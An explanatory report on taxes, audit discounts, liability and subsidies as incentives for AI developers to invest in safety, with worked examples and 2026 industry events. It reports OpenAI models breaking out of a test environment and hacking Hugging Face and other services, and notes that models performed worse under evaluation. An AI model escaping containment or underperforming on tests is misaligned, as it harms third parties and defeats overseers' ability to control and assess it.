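# Taxes, audit-based tax discounts, civil liability and subsidies as incentives for AI safety

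## Why AI developers may spend too little on safety

AI developers, the companies that train AI models and offer them to others, decide largely for themselves how much to spend on safety. They can test a model for dangerous abilities before release, hire outside experts to attack its safeguards, monitor how customers use it, or delay its release to fix a fault. All of this costs money or time. Governments can change the financial return on this spending through taxes, tax reductions, legal liability and subsidies. These policies matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research by an international group of experts, training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a small number of models underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault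 in one model can spread to every product that depends on it.

The economic case for intervention is that AI developers, left to themselves, will spend less on safety than would be best for everyone their models affect. Economists call this a market failure. Each company decides sensibly given the prices it faces, but those prices don't fully reflect its effects on other people. For AI, this case rests more on theory than on measurement. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and relied on economic principles and evidence from other fields.

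### Harm to outsiders

An external harm is harm that falls on people other than the company that caused it and its customers. The idea goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 used industrial smoke as an example. A factory pays for its coal and workers but not for the dirty air its neighbours breathe, so it burns more coal than it would if it had to pay for the smoke. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) applies the idea to AI. A model that makes cyberattacks cheaper earns money for its developer, while the victims pay for the damage and for better defences. The paper also treats catastrophic risks, such as the use of AI to develop biological weapons, as external harms, because private companies collect the gains from frontier development while the risk is spread across society and future generations. The legal scholar Arbel (2025), in *Tax Levers for a Safer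 AI Future*, calls this a "capability-safety gap".

Harm to a product's own users works differently. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that sells licences for an algorithm to households. A household buys only if the benefit, minus the harm it expects to suffer from using the algorithm, is at least as large as the price. The most the developer can charge is therefore:

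price = benefit to the user − expected harm to the user

Expected harm to other people does not appear in the formula. Suppose a subscription is worth $500 to a customer who expects its faults to cost $100. The customer will pay up to $400, and the developer can earn up to $100 more by removing the faults. If the same faults cost a stranger $100 instead, the customer will pay up to $500 and the developer earns nothing extra by removing them. The developer in the model also dislikes harm to others, but only as one member of the public among many. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that an unregulated market is unlikely to reduce AI's risks as much as would be best for society.

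Developers' incentive to prevent an accident depends on the kind of accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that competition already pushes developers to fix frequent faults that drive customers away. One example is hallucination, in which a language model presents invented claims as fact. Unreliability slows the adoption of AI in areas such as core financial services, and a company that solved the problem would gain a large advantage. Developers get no such reward for preventing rare catastrophes, because a slightly smaller chance of a disaster that has never happened is hard to sell. A start-up under pressure to raise revenue may also be unable to wait for the long-term benefit.

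Trout cites two pieces of evidence that developers neglect these risks. According to press reports, leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and in a survey, 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence seems suggestive but not conclusive, since wanting more research does not establish how much would be enough. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and his article recommends compulsory insurance, although the company did not fund the research.

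Some of the harm a developer causes to outsiders also hurts the developer. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 points out that a risky release can damage users' trust and the company's reputation, and that in the long run this might outweigh the short-term pressure to release quickly. This deterrent is weakest where harms are, in the words of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source".

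### Safety knowledge that rivals can use free

Much knowledge about AI safety is a public good, meaning that many people can use it at once and its producer cannot easily withhold it from those who have not paid. If one developer publishes a way to detect that a model behaves well only during tests, every rival can use the method without sharing the cost. Suppose the research costs $50m and would save each of five developers $20m. Together they would save $100m, but no single developer would save enough to cover the cost alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise argues that free-riding keeps investment in safety below the social optimum even when everyone recognises the common benefit.

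This applies more to some safety work than to other work. Trout distinguishes small improvements to established techniques, which companies have made extensively, from exploratory research that may require scientific breakthroughs, such as ways to build systems that engineers could formally prove safe. He expects the market to undersupply exploratory research because its costs come early and its benefits spread widely. The argument is weaker for a filter that a developer has tuned to its own model, since rivals would find it hard to reuse. Benefits can also go to deployers, the companies or people who put a developer's model to use. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows that a model's provider may underinvest because it is not fully paid for the gains its safety work creates.

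### Buyers who cannot see how safe a model is

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a used-car market in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones. Buyers offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars find it too low and withdraw, so the average quality falls and buyers lower their offers again. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this argument to AI and concludes that the market will reward a company's precautions too little if the company cannot demonstrate them to outsiders. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) warns that safer AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) can also lose out to agents without checks, because rigorous checks can make an agent slower and more expensive to run.

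Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how people choose in such a market. Participants worked on three tasks over ten rounds, and in each round they could delegate the decision to an AI system from a pool that contained some poor ones. Without information about quality, they used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when poor systems were common. When the researchers disclosed each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, participants avoided the poor systems much better, though the benefit shrank as poor systems became more common. With full disclosure, which the researchers tried only in the pool with the most poor systems, participants avoided the poor systems but delegated only about 58% of decisions, even though the good systems were right 90% of the time.

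The experiment concerned accuracy, which buyers have good reason to care about and can learn about from experience. The chance of a rare disaster is much harder to discover, and even developers may not know it. Developers do know more than their customers about training data, problems during development and internal test results. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current tests as unreliable predictors of how a model will behave in real use, partly because models in some experiments performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere.

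Even perfect information would solve only part of the problem, because a buyer who knew exactly how dangerous a model was to strangers would still have little financial reason to pay more for a safer one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly concludes that where external harm is large and outsiders know little, disclosure alone will not restore the incentive to invest in safety, and liability has to do so.

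### The cost of delay

Safety tests take time, and a developer that postpones a release to run more of them may lose market share to a less cautious competitor. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), one obstacle is that each company may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down. A developer could therefore release early even if it wants more time for safety and believes its competitors do too. Economists have studied such races for years, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism. Its model separates the factors that affect racing, including the danger to others, and calculates the size of each. Several leading developers have voluntarily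 adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on whether these work over the long term.

### Market-based instruments and direct rules

A market-based instrument changes the price of a company's options but lets the company choose among them. A direct rule requires or forbids a specific action, such as running a particular test or releasing a model. The distinction comes from environmental policy. *Lessons From the American Experiment With Market-Based Environmental Policies* (Stavins, 2001) defines market-based instruments as regulations that encourage behaviour through market signals instead of explicit directives. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) calls direct rules "prescriptive" or "command-and-control" regulation.

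Economists often prefer prices to uniform standards because some companies can cut pollution much more cheaply than others, and the regulator seldom knows which. A uniform standard forces some factories to make expensive cuts and gives those that can cut cheaply no reason to go beyond the limit. Under a tax on pollution, each factory keeps cutting as long as a further cut costs less than the tax, so the cheapest reductions come first. Stavins cites a survey of eight studies of air pollution in which conventional rules cost between 1.07 and 22 times as much as the cheapest alternative. This range is too wide to assume a large saving in every industry.

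Direct rules also have advantages, some of which seem relevant to AI. The EPA considers technology standards particularly useful where emissions are costly to measure but the required equipment is easy to check for. Similarly, nobody can measure the probability that a model will cause a disaster, but an inspector can check whether a developer ran a required test. The EPA also sees a use for prohibitions where the best level of pollution is at or near zero. Faivre and Cen acknowledge that a company may treat a tax as a fee and continue as before. That is tolerable if the fee covers the harm, but it could be dangerous if the government has set the fee too low.

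Four market-based instruments could raise spending on AI safety. A risk-based tax charges developers more for more dangerous systems. The textbook version, a Pigouvian tax, equals the expected harm to outsiders, which is the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. An audit discount reduces the tax for developers whose systems pass an independent audit. Civil liability makes developers pay damages to people their systems have harmed. Subsidies use public money to lower the cost of safety research or reward its results, through tax credits, grants, prizes or government purchases.

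Sources differ on which instruments count as market-based. The EPA includes taxes and subsidies but leaves out liability, while Stavins includes liability rules because they encourage firms to consider the damage their decisions might do. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) uses a broader category that also covers insurance and procurement. The differences between the problems these instruments address matter more in practice. Taxes and liability can charge a developer for harm to others, but they do not stop rivals from copying its research. A subsidy seems a more natural remedy for that problem. An audit can give buyers and tax authorities information they could not obtain themselves.

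### An example developer

An example with invented figures shows how far private and social interests can diverge. A developer is about to release a model that may cause $20bn of harm. The developer would bear $2bn of this through lost business and the cost of repairs, and outsiders would bear the other $18bn. The developer can choose no safety programme or one of three that reduce the probability of the harm.

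| Safety programme | Cost of programme | Probability of harm | Expected harm to outsiders | Total cost to the developer | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $180m | $20m | $200m |
| Basic | $30m | 0.6% | $108m | $42m | $150m |
| Extended | $80m | 0.3% | $54m | $86m | $140m |
| Maximal | $200m | 0.25% | $45m | $205m | $250m |

The total cost to society is the cost of the programme plus the expected harm to everyone, including the developer. The basic programme costs $30m and leaves a 0.6% chance of $20bn in harm, which is an expected harm of $120m, so the total is $150m. The developer counts only its own loss of $2bn, so its expected loss is $12m and its total cost is $42m.

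The extended programme is best for society, with a total cost of $140m in safety spending and expected harm. Without intervention, the developer's own costs are lowest with no programme, at $20m. Skipping the extended programme saves the developer $66m but leaves outsiders with an additional $126m of expected harm. The maximal programme is too expensive for society as well, because it costs $120m more than the extended one and prevents only another $10m of expected harm. The best outcome for society therefore still includes some risk.

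A small increase in the developer's share of the harm would not change its choice. The developer would prefer the basic programme only if it stood to lose more than $7.5bn in an accident, and the extended programme only if it stood to lose more than about $16.7bn, which may be more than a real company could pay.

The example treats the probabilities as known, but in reality they are not. The basic programme would be best for society if all four were a quarter lower, and the maximal one would be best if they were more than twelve times as high. Guerreiro and colleagues note that experts disagree widely about AI's dangers, citing Geoffrey Hinton, who has expressed serious concern, and Yann LeCun, who thinks the benefits far outweigh the risks. Both pioneered neural networks, the technology behind current AI models.

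The example also leaves out competitors. A real developer might lose sales while it ran the extended programme, and if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model in the meantime, the programme would prevent less harm than the table shows. The table also expresses every harm in dollars, although money cannot restore lives or reverse a permanent loss. It treats a 1% chance of losing $20bn as equivalent to a certain loss of $200m, but a society particularly worried about irreversible disasters might reasonably pay more than $200m to avoid the risk.

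## How competition affects spending on safety

The example developer had no competitors, but real developers and the deployers that build products on their models do. Competition can raise or lower safety spending, because it rewards both reliability and early release. Two economic models describe these pressures between a developer and its deployers, and events in 2026 give some evidence about rivalry among developers.

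### One developer and several competing deployers

Tsoy models a single developer that supplies a language model to two or more competing deployers. In one example, the deployers are travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot lowers an agency's running costs but sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, which damage the agency's reputation or lead to a penalty. The developer bears none of these losses directly.

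The companies act in a fixed order:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. The developer bargains with each deployer separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The deployers decide how much to produce, and their combined output determines prices.

Tsoy solves the model backwards from the last step, because a developer choosing its safety budget has to anticipate the fees and the deployers' own spending. Safety training here means collecting examples and training the model on them. A deployer's cost for each unit it produces is:

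cost per unit = a + b / N^β

In this formula, a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, b is the size of the avoidable accident cost, N is the amount of safety data, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as N grows. This is a power law, which researchers have also found between the amount of training data and the errors of language models. If β is 0.5, a company has to quadruple its data to halve the avoidable cost.

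The developer's data help every deployer, but they suit each deployer's task less well than the deployer's own data. Tsoy therefore sets N = k + n^ρ, where k is the number of examples from the deployer, n is the number from the developer, and ρ lies between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, then 10,000 of the developer's examples are worth 100 of the deployer's own.

Each deployer has a target for N, the total number of examples, at which another example would cost as much as it saves. It collects only the examples still needed to reach that target after the developer's training. When the developer does less, the deployers make up the difference and the total stays at the target, but they add nothing if the developer has already exceeded it.

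### Who spends too much and who too little

Competition gives deployers an extra reason to invest in safety. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain to the deployer but not to the industry as a whole, so deployers spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. With five deployers, a β of 1 and moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas give a target about 1.5 times the most profitable level for the industry.

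Deployers may still spend too little on safety from society's point of view. Tsoy calculates "market welfare", which adds the customers' benefit from the products to the companies' profits. By that measure, the five deployers in the example spend too little, and deployers would spend too much only if there were at least eight of them. Market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers and any effects on outsiders. When Tsoy includes customers' uncompensated harm, the best level of safety spending usually rises if training can prevent most of that harm. If training can't prevent most of it, the best level can fall, because safer products are cheaper to supply, so companies sell more of them and each sale brings some unavoidable harm.

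As the number of deployers grows, their safety target falls, because each has a smaller business and so less to gain from preventing accidents.

The developer invests in safety because deployers pay higher fees for a safer model, but it has to share the gain with them. Under a flat subscription and equal bargaining power, it receives half. It has also paid for the training before bargaining begins, so a deployer doesn't need to compensate it for that cost. Together the deployers would be willing to pay for more safety, but each bargains alone. Under these terms, if ρ is 0.5, the developer collects only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's profit. A price per token (the unit of text that a language model processes) weakens its incentive further, because the deployer's costs then rise with every sale, leaving less profit to share.

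As long as deployers do some safety training themselves, the developer's low spending makes safety more expensive without making the products less safe. Each deployer pays for work that the developer could have done once for all of them. The developer's spending determines how safe the products are only when deployers no longer do any safety training of their own.

### Minimum standards and subsidies in Tsoy's model

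A minimum standard never lowers total safety in this model. A standard for finished products that is below the level deployers would reach anyway changes nothing. A higher standard makes the products safer, and the developer does not respond by spending less on safety.

A standard for the developer's model leads deployers that still do their own training to do less of it, so total safety rises only when the developer's contribution alone exceeds the deployers' target. A moderate standard can still increase the industry's profit by moving work to the developer, which can do it once for everyone. If the standard is too strict, the developer may leave the market.

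The best recipient of a subsidy depends on whether deployers are still training. While they are, subsidizing them makes products safer, whereas subsidizing the developer mostly replaces the deployers' own spending. Once they have stopped, the developer is the better recipient. Tsoy suggests the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit. Fines for accidents also raise safety and need no public money, but they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. If the government only moves existing accident costs from deployers to the developer, safety spending stays the same, because the developer raises its fees to cover them.

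Tsoy analyses everyday errors and excludes catastrophes. The accident formula assumes that errors become steadily rarer as companies add data, and it counts only losses that the companies bear. The model also assumes perfect enforcement, similar deployers and safety training that does not make the AI less useful. In an extension with several developers, safety spending stays the same and only the fees fall. However, these developers do not race to release first, unlike those in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Tsoy's results therefore seem more informative about travel agency chatbots than about the release of a frontier model.

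### How a weak standard can lower safety

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found that a minimum safety standard can make products less safe. Their basic model has one developer and one deployer, who first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the product to some level of safety, and the deployer can improve it further. Revenue is proportional to the product's final safety. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so doubling its contribution quadruples its cost.

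The table applies the paper's formulas to its simplest numerical example, with the revenue split equally. The units are arbitrary.

| Minimum standard | Developer's contribution | Deployer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the deployer's product only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
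| 0.5 for the developer's model and 1 for the deployer's product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, the developer contributes 0.25 because a less safe product would earn less. When the law requires the deployer to reach 0.49, the developer can stop contributing, because the deployer still makes a tiny profit doing all the work itself and so stays in business. The developer saves its entire safety budget and loses very little revenue. With these figures, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some weak standard for the deployer alone will lower safety however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

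Standards for both companies can double safety in this example and raise both companies' profits. Without them, each company stops working on safety early because it pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half of the additional revenue. Both would earn more if each contributed more, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so. A legal requirement solves this problem, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. The researchers also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies choose performance as well as safety, and found both effects again.

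Tsoy attributes the different result to the cost function in the earlier paper and to its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The assumptions about how deployers behave without regulation seem decisive. In Tsoy's model, unregulated deployers already make up for a developer's low spending, so a weak standard gives the developer no new opportunity to save money. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated deployer adds the same improvement whatever the developer has done, so a developer that cuts back ends up with a worse product and less revenue unless a standard forces the deployer to fill the gap.

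A developer's incentive to invest in safety also depends on when it bargains with the deployer. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on revenue shares before either invests, so a developer that leaves safety work to the deployer keeps its full share. In Tsoy's model, they bargain after the developer has invested, and a deployer that faces more safety work will pay a lower fee.

Neither paper tests its assumptions on data from real companies. A travel agency can probably correct bad booking advice with its own examples, as Tsoy assumes, but removing a dangerous ability from a model that someone else controls would be much harder. For such faults, a standard that applies only to deployers looks risky, and both papers give reasons to include the developer.

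### Rivalry between developers in 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, changed its safety policy in 2026 because delaying could cause it to fall behind competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from February, made the company's promises to delay depend on competitors.

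Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, if it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. It does not promise to wait if a competitor is close behind and has poor safeguards.

Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses and others do not, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes another reason for the change. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached that level.

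The new policy is good evidence that a leading developer expects to lose a lot by slowing down alone, but weaker evidence that it actually would. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer restrictions, and it acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The old promise was also less firm than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post whose author had pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

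Version 3.0 also recommends that third parties oversee all relevant frontier developers. Laufer and colleagues similarly argue that companies may want rules that bind others as well as themselves, although their model concerns a developer and its deployer, not two rivals.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path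 to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also paused some training after incidents that summer.

These pauses do not contradict Anthropic's new policy, which permits the company to stop but no longer promises that it will in a close race. A developer that considers only its own interests will pause if:

cost of the delay < reduction in the developer's own expected losses

Competition makes the delay more expensive. A public accident increases the losses a developer can expect from carrying on, because customers may leave, victims may sue and governments may impose rules. The pauses show that developers sometimes stop despite market pressure, at least for a few weeks. They provide much less evidence about whether a developer would stop for many months, as Anthropic's old policy could have required. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring added about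 20% to the computing costs of the work it covered, but did not say how much business it had lost.

Reputation probably played a part, since the hacking was public and had a well-known victim. But OpenAI also slowed work on Astra, a model that had not been involved, after preliminary evidence that it might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks. The decision is some evidence that developers will act before a particular model causes harm, although it came only weeks after other OpenAI models had caused harm.

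There is less evidence about fear of regulation. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra. A company might do this because it hoped to avoid stricter rules, or because it wanted to cooperate on a security problem. OpenAI also had a direct interest in containment, because models that escape from a test environment can damage its systems. A long pause over a danger unknown to the public and the government would be better evidence that a developer will put safety first without outside pressure, but outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it.

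## Taxes that rise with the risk of an AI system

A developer deciding whether to pause a release or pay for more safety work counts its own expected losses. A Pigouvian tax adds the expected harm to outsiders to the developer's costs before any accident happens. The right amount follows from two sums for each safety programme that the developer could choose:

cost to the developer = cost of programme + (probability of harm × developer's loss) + tax

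cost to society = cost of programme + (probability of harm × developer's loss) + (probability of harm × outsiders' loss)

The two sums are equal if:

tax = probability of harm × outsiders' loss

If the government sets the tax this way for every programme, the programme that costs the developer least also costs society least. An accident with the example developer's model would cost outsiders $18bn. Without a safety programme, the probability of an accident is 1%, so the tax is $180m. The extended programme reduces the probability to 0.3% and the tax to $54m.

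| Safety programme | Developer's cost before tax | Pigouvian tax | Total with Pigouvian tax | Total with flat tax of $54m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20m | $180m | $200m | $74m |
| Basic | $42m | $108m | $150m | $96m |
| Extended | $86m | $54m | $140m | $140m |
| Maximal | $205m | $45m | $250m | $259m |

With the Pigouvian tax, the extended programme is the developer's cheapest option, at $140m in total. It costs $66m more than doing nothing but lowers the developer's tax by $126m. A flat tax of $54m raises the same revenue from a developer with the extended programme, but the developer would owe it under any programme, so doing nothing remains cheapest, at $74m.

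Only the differences between the tax amounts affect the choice of programme. If the government gave every developer $50m back regardless of its choice, the extended programme would still be cheapest. But the overall level of the tax affects whether the developer releases the model at all. Suppose the model would earn $120m before these costs, and that this was its entire value to society. Without a tax, the developer would release it and keep $100m. With the Pigouvian tax, even the cheapest option costs $140m, so the developer would hold the model back and society would avoid a net loss. But customers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it, so a full Pigouvian tax could also stop some models that are worth releasing.

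A tax on profits doesn't change the choice of programme either. If a developer can deduct its safety spending and its losses from accidents, a 20% profits tax reduces the cost of every option by a fifth. Doing nothing then costs $16m and the extended programme about $69m.

### Taxes on tokens and computing power

Most proposals for AI taxes use a quantity that companies already record. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a token tax, which is a percentage surcharge on the tokens that a model processes for its final users. The tax is meant to replace revenue that governments could lose if AI displaces workers, not to make models safer. If the example developer sold 54 trillion tokens at $10 per million, a 10% token tax would cost it $54m. This is the flat tax in the table, because the developer would owe the same amount with or without a safety programme.

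A token tax could still reduce harm by reducing use. Faivre and Cen write that a company might respond to an AI tax by doing less of the taxed activity, switching to a less harmful alternative or raising its prices, which lowers demand. But the effect on safety could be small. If a token tax reduced use of the example developer's model by 10%, and the probability of an accident fell in proportion, the expected harm to outsiders would fall by $18m, compared with $126m under the extended programme.

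Faivre and Cen suggest taxing sales to users when harm rises with use. But some harm doesn't rise with use, and they suggest taxing an earlier stage, such as development, when the activity itself is dangerous and the harm is hard to reverse. Their example is a frontier model that anyone can obtain without safeguards.

An earlier proposal was aimed at safety. In *Brian Slesinsky on AI taxes (from my email)*, Slesinsky suggested in 2023 a small tax on API calls, the requests that other programs send to a language model. He considered chatbots relatively safe because a person reads each answer and can stop at any time. A tax on each call would discourage people from running models in unsupervised loops. But it would also encourage them to pack more work into each call, or to use a more capable model that needs fewer calls, and neither is obviously safer.

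A tax on computing power is more closely linked to danger if it applies to training, because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models. Irwin and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order both used training compute as a proxy for capability and risk. They object that computing power is an unstable measure. If a developer produces the same 1,000 tokens with half the computation, its tax halves even though the output is worth the same. The objection also applies to safety, because the more efficient model could be just as dangerous.

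Safety work also uses computing power, so a tax on all computation would make monitoring like OpenAI's more expensive. A safety tax on computation would therefore need to exempt monitoring, but developers would then have a reason to report ordinary computation as monitoring.

### Choosing a tax base

The tax base is the quantity that the government taxes. A good base for a safety tax would track risk closely, be easy to measure and be hard to avoid, but none of the candidates meets all three criteria.

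| Tax base | Link to danger | Measurement | Ways to avoid the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Moderate; follows capability but not safeguards | Fairly easy where developers rent from large cloud providers | Train more efficiently, stay just below a threshold or train abroad |
| Tokens | Weak; follows use, whatever its purpose | Billing records exist, but developers can misreport them | Run a model on one's own computers |
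| Revenue | Weak; follows commercial success | Easy for a company that sells only AI, harder for others | Attribute income to other products |
| Electricity | Very weak | Easy to meter, but hard to separate AI from other computing | Move data centres |
| Risk score | Strong if the score is accurate | Hard | Prepare for the tests without reducing the danger |

Tokens are hard to count, partly because the same sentence can contain a different number of them depending on its language and on how a model divides text. Irwin and colleagues also warn that a developer could underreport its tokens, secretly substitute a cheaper model or conceal the tokens a model uses for reasoning before it answers. They propose three stages of checking. Cloud companies would first compare the developer's figures with their own records. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average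 use of similar models. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model generates its output. Researchers haven't yet solved the technical problems of the first two stages, so for now a token tax would depend on these audits, which are the most intrusive stage.

Only the risk score rewards a developer directly for making a model safer. Faivre and Cen discuss a version in which companies pay less if their systems do well on public safety tests. They consider this design fragile because a company could pass the test while changing little about the underlying risk. A tax authority can't judge a model's dangers from accounts and electricity meters, so it would probably have to rely on independent audits. Public expertise is also scarce. According to Faivre and Cen, the US budget for 2026 provided up to $10m for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced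 models. The example developer's $54m tax could fund the center at that level for more than five years, if the law reserved the money for it.

Faivre and Cen also think taxes are unsuitable for some harms, whatever the tax base. A tax on discrimination or lost privacy could imply that a company may violate people's rights as long as it pays.

### Sweden's refunded charge on nitrogen oxides

Since 1992, Sweden has charged large combustion plants for emitting nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and acid rain. The government returns nearly all the money to the plants in proportion to the useful energy they produce, so a plant makes a net gain if it emits less than average per unit of energy and a net loss if it emits more. Emissions per unit of energy fell markedly after the charge began, as operators adjusted their combustion and installed cleaning equipment. The plants also had to comply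 with emission limits, which may have caused some of the drop.

The refund made a high charge more acceptable to industry, and a similar design could make an AI tax easier to pass. But two features of the Swedish case would be difficult to copy. Plants can measure their emissions continuously, whereas nobody can measure a model's probability of causing a disaster. The charge also covers many plants, so each gets back only a tiny part of its own payment.

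With only a few frontier developers, the refund would weaken the incentive. If five developers of equal size shared the revenue, each would get back a fifth of what it paid. For the example developer, the extended programme's tax advantage over the basic one would fall from $54m to $43m. The extended programme costs it $44m more before tax, so it would choose the basic one. With six developers, the advantage would be $45m, and it would narrowly favour the extended programme. A tax with a refund based on sales would also reward expansion, and it would do less than an ordinary tax to discourage the release of dangerous models.

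### How much to charge

People who disagree about the probability of a disaster will disagree about the tax by the same factor. If the disaster would do $18bn of harm to outsiders, the tax is $1.8m at a probability of 0.01%, $18m at 0.1%, $180m at 1% and $1.8bn at 10%. The lowest tax would be a minor expense for a frontier developer, while the highest could stop the release.

An error matters less if it leaves the ranking of the programmes unchanged. Suppose the probabilities in the example are correct but the tax authority misjudges all of them by the same factor. If its estimates are about a fifth too low, the tax falls far enough for the developer to prefer the basic programme. If they are less than a third of the true values, the developer does nothing. The developer switches to the wasteful maximal programme only if the estimates are more than 13 times the true values. A smaller overestimate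 could still lead the developer to abandon a useful model, because at ten times the correct rate the extended programme would cost it $626m in total.

These thresholds depend on the invented figures, but they show that a tax authority most needs to know how much each programme reduces the risk, since the developer responds to the difference in tax. An estimate of the overall danger from AI would not provide this. Guerreiro and colleagues add that Pigouvian taxes fall short of the best outcome when developers and regulators hold different beliefs about risk and the regulator cannot observe the developers' beliefs.

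### Prices or limits

A government that doubts its estimates could set a limit instead of a price. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared the two under uncertainty. With complete information they achieve the same result, because each price leads companies to choose a particular quantity. He also argued that, in principle, the government needs the same information to find the right price as to find the right quantity, contrary to the common claim that prices require less.

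The two methods differ when costs turn out higher or lower than expected. A tax fixes what a company pays for each unit of risk but leaves the amount of risk uncertain, while a limit fixes the amount of risk but leaves the cost of compliance uncertain. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight might secure the flights at the lowest cost, but it could also bring too few planes, which would be disastrous. It is better to order the flights, even if some cost more than necessary.

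*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) restates the rule from the original work that governments should use a price if the benefit of further reductions changes more slowly than their cost, and a limit if it changes faster.

For example, a regulator might expect ten units of safety work to be ideal because the tenth should cost $10m and prevent $10m of harm. It could require ten units or tax the developer $10m for each unit the developer leaves out. If each unit then costs $4m more than expected, the ideal amount falls to nine.

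Suppose first that the benefit is steep. Each unit the developer leaves out raises the harm that the next one would have prevented by $3m, while the cost of a unit falls by only $1m. Under the tax the developer stops at six units, where another would cost $10m and prevent $22m of harm. The resulting loss to society is $18m, compared with $2m under the requirement. If the two slopes are reversed, the developer stops at about 8.7 units, and the tax causes a loss of only $0.2m against $2m for the requirement. When costs and benefits follow straight lines, as they do here:

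loss under the tax ÷ loss under the limit = (slope of benefit ÷ slope of cost)²

Whether a tax or a firm requirement is better for AI probably depends on the type of harm. A tax is suitable if every additional million answers from a chatbot cause roughly the same number of harmful mistakes, because each reduction in use then has about the same benefit. A firm requirement seems better if a model becomes much more dangerous once it can help an amateur make a biological weapon, because a small shortfall in safeguards could then cause great harm.

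Like the EPA, Weitzman saw an advantage in direct rules where harm is hard to measure but a precaution is easy to check. His example is an open-pit mine whose pollution seeps into nearby water.

A limit still has to apply to something measurable. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable allowances for the computation that companies use to run their models. A company that used less than its allowance could sell the rest. The main aim is to save energy and help smaller companies compete. Like a flat tax on computing power, the system would not directly reward developers for safer computation.

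### Slower adoption and limits for particular sectors

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study taxes on AI's users instead of its developers. Each sector of their model economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will turn out to be disastrous. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched can't go back. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so it is useful to wait and learn more about the risk before most of the economy depends on the technology.

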